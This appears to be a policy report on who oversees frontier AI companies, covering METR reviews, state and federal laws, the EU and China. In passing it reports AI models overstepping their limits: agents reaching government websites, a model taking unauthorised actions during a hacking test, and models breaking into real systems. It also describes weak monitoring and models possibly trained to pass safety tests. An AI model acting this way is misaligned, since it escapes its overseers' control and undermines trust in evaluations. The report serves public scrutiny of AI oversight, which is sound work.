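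Staff can miss things too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's filters against biological weapons were off for eleven months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. When Anthropic discovered this, it revised its earlier risk assessment to a less favourable one. The company deserves credit for publishing the lapse, but the public had to rely on it to do so.

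The disclosure appeared in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also raised its risk rating for misaligned models, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's report includes a review of this assessment by its own AI model, Claude. The review may catch mistakes in the argument, but it is a poor safeguard against a flaw in Claude itself.

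Employees can warn the public when they think internal checks have failed. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

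The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio then urged other safety-minded employees to leave the leading companies. Resignations attract attention, but they remove people who would notice the next problem. A protected way to report danger without resigning would avoid that loss, if the person receiving the report could act on it.

### Outside reviewers who need permission

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, is the best-known outside reviewer of these companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its trial assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside the companies, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

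In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples it had left out of the public version.

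If models are safe mainly because they are weak, they will become less safe as they become more capable, unless the safeguards also improve. METR's agreement with Anthropic is therefore weak evidence about the safety of later models.

The three reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have cut or blocked their review but did neither. That October, METR's separate report *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) described weaknesses in how OpenAI had monitored its own AI agents.

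Anthropic has since given METR much more access. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on 15 October the company announced it would give six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team. It also gave up its veto over publication of their risk analysis.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from AI-run research had been low in July. But it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the early warning threshold the company had set for it.

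Readers can't easily check this judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern in a race, but the cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. METR was at least able to disclose the cuts and describe what was missing.

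In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has said that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties would have to withdraw. Amodei had compared embedded reviewers to the officials who supervise banks from inside, but those officials have legal powers, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

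Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, but goes too far in calling it no check at all. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's methods and questioned whether the company had crossed its own threshold. An outsider without access could not have done this as credibly. A law guaranteeing this access would fix the main weakness.

It would not fix another problem, which Cotra (2026) describes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report good results on tests of their models' behaviour, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests and little else. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a test without knowing whether the test measures anything useful. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the underlying evidence, so that more people can work out what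 to measure.

### State laws and the dispute over pre-emption

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of the largest AI models, with the heaviest duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a safety plan and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue.

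The law's definition of a critical incident is narrow. A loss of control over a model counts if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents on government websites hurt nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report them under this law. This is a serious gap, because harmless near-misses allowed the nuclear industry to measure its risk.

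New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Voters in each state can replace the officials who enforce these laws. But neither law gives those officials the power to approve a model before its release, and they get most of their information from the companies. Towns can refuse permission for data centres, which can slow a company down but gives residents no say over what a model can do.

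The federal government may override state AI laws. Congress considered banning them in 2025, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. A president's order cannot repeal a state law by itself. In late October 2026, draft federal bills were still under debate.

Anthropic wrote one of those drafts, and it leaked. Mowshowitz judges it stronger in some ways than a rival bill and weaker in others. He is not sure the draft would be better than no federal law, because it would override so much state law. Calvin complained that the draft would also make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

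A good argument for national rules is that a model released in California is available in every other state, so the harm does not stay where the decision was made. Complying with fifty different laws could also be costly. But these reasons justify a national minimum, not a ban on stricter state laws. If Congress replaced the state laws with a weaker federal one, the country would have fewer checks.

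### Washington's power to stop a model

The federal government has already forced a company to withdraw two of its models, without a new law. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework", under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a Lawfare analysis, argues that this amounts to a licensing system.

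The Trump administration's AI testing framework is by far the strongest check on AI in the United States, but the public knows very little about it. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), a report by The Information, shows that this was still true in early November. Voters can't tell whether the government stopped a dangerous model or made a mistake, or whether it would treat a company with better political connections the same way. They need some information about these decisions to hold the president accountable.

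The administration took a much softer line in public. On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the AI safety accord that Gan doubted would slow the race. Its formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

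In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report that the companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and have a committee of directors read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it. The text leaves open the possibility that Congress will one day turn the promises into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

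An accord without penalties depends on the auditors' honesty. If each AI company can choose and pay its own auditor, the auditor will have the same reason to please its client as the pollution auditors in Gujarat had. The government could avoid this by assigning auditors and paying them from a shared fund.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can investigate AI companies without their cooperation. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. According to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other companies. The agency is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive business practices, which lets it act if a company misleads customers about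 safety. It has no clear power over a dangerous model that the company describes honestly.

Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over documents. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida filed a similar suit in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot had encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI points to its protections for young users and says it wants to work with states on rules for the industry.

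In November, nonprofit groups including Public Citizen asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from further developing the most advanced AI models (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, 2026). The groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on the company leaders' own warnings about the technology. A victory would give a judge enormous power over AI, but American courts have been reluctant to rule on technological danger, as opponents of the Cassini spacecraft found. The attorneys general have an easier task because they can point to people who have already been harmed.

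### Europe, China and the United Nations

The European Union has the most complete law on advanced AI outside China. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

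In 2026 European lawmakers agreed to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents reached the government websites during training and evaluation, so similar behaviour by an unreleased model might fall outside the Act. The Commission answers to the elected European Parliament and to the EU's courts, but Europeans have no control over a model that a company uses only inside its offices in California.

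China already requires companies to register many public chatbots and assess their security before launch. On 3 November 2026, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the ifeng news report *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned the same month that an AI that rapidly improved itself could threaten human survival. The government can stop a Chinese company's product quickly. But Chinese citizens can't vote the government out, and journalists have little freedom to report its mistakes.

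Countries have made a few promises to one another. When Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, they agreed to share information about the dangers of AI. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it (The Next Web, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*).

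Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The UN set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel cannot inspect a company or stop a model. A body with those powers would need the agreement of the governments of the countries where the companies are based. Trump's opposition to slowing down makes such an agreement unlikely soon, although the warning in *Qiushi* suggests that China may be more open to some limits than many Americans assume.

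### Which checks are independent of the companies?

| Who decides | What they can see | What they can stop | To whom they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company executives and boards | Whatever staff record and report | Training and release | Shareholders, and in some companies a nonprofit or trust |
| METR | What a company lets it see | Nothing | Its own board |
| Transluce | Traces on the public web | Nothing | Its own board |
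| California | Published plans, incident reports and staff complaints | Breaches of its law, through fines | State voters and courts |
| US Commerce Department | Models that companies share, and evidence it keeps secret | A model's release, through export controls | The president and the courts |
| FTC | Documents and testimony it can demand | Unfair or deceptive practices | The president and the courts |
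| European Commission | Documents and models it can demand | A model's sale in the EU | European Parliament and EU courts |
| Chinese government | Registered services and whatever it demands | Any service in China | The Communist Party |
| United Nations | Mostly published research | Nothing | Member states |

Of these, Transluce gathers facts most independently, because it needs nobody's permission to read the public web. The FTC, the courts and the European Commission can demand evidence that a company would rather withhold, though they have to know what to ask for. California, the White House accord and METR rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose, so they could easily miss a problem that the company itself has missed.

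Government testers can also find problems without relying on a company to notice them first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave the company's Mythos 5 model internet access during a hacking test and saw it take a series of unauthorised actions. The institute published its own report in August, but it cannot block a model's release.

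Companies do not always explain incidents well. In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests. Calvin points out that the company told Congress in a letter that the cause was best understood as a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that position. By the end of August it was blaming both poor security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Members of Congress who had only the letter would have thought that fixing the configuration was enough.

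The same three cases show that outside testing carries risk. The models reached the internet because of a mistake in a testing environment that another organisation had set up. Sagan's warning about extra guards applies here, since each new tester who runs a dangerous model without its safeguards adds another place from which it can escape.

### Public opinion and the case for light regulation

Most Americans want AI development to slow down. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the polling organisation AP-NORC found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both main parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In one, a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat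 or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

A survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America, who were more nervous. An international rule based on American fears might therefore seem unfair to countries that expect to gain more from AI.

The polls also leave out trade-offs. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a law that would delay a new medicine or eliminate jobs in their region. Members of the citizens' assemblies on AI had time to consider such trade-offs, unlike respondents to a short survey. The polls therefore show that the public wants more caution, but not which rules it would accept or what it would give up for them.

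Supporters of light regulation say that strict rules would mean losing large benefits. Trump has said that AI will bring "unbelievable growth", and investment in data centres has already lifted the American economy and stock market. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he backs rapid construction of data centres despite the concerns of nearby residents. Delay can also lead to deaths, as it did with drug approval.

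They also worry about foreign rivals. Trump said that critics "want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". Restrictions on American companies alone could give their rivals time to catch up, and in Gan's model those rivals would slow down only partly. This is a serious objection to a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one to reporting duties and inspections, which need not take long. China is also preparing stricter rules of its own. A large lead could even make it safer to slow down, since the leader could lose some of it and still be ahead.

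Their hardest argument to answer is that the harm is uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to correct most errors, and nobody has yet shown how to measure the danger that worries Cotra. A government that set detailed technical standards now could easily require the wrong tests, but a government can demand evidence without knowing which tests are right. The obligation to report near-misses, for example, would have been useful in June without requiring anyone to agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

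Regulation that is light on paper has not given companies much freedom or certainty either. Anthropic had to withdraw its models for almost three weeks under a system that officially required no licence. Like Biogen in Cambridge, AI companies might prefer strict rules to unpredictable ones if Congress offered them a published standard, a deadline for decisions and a right to appeal.
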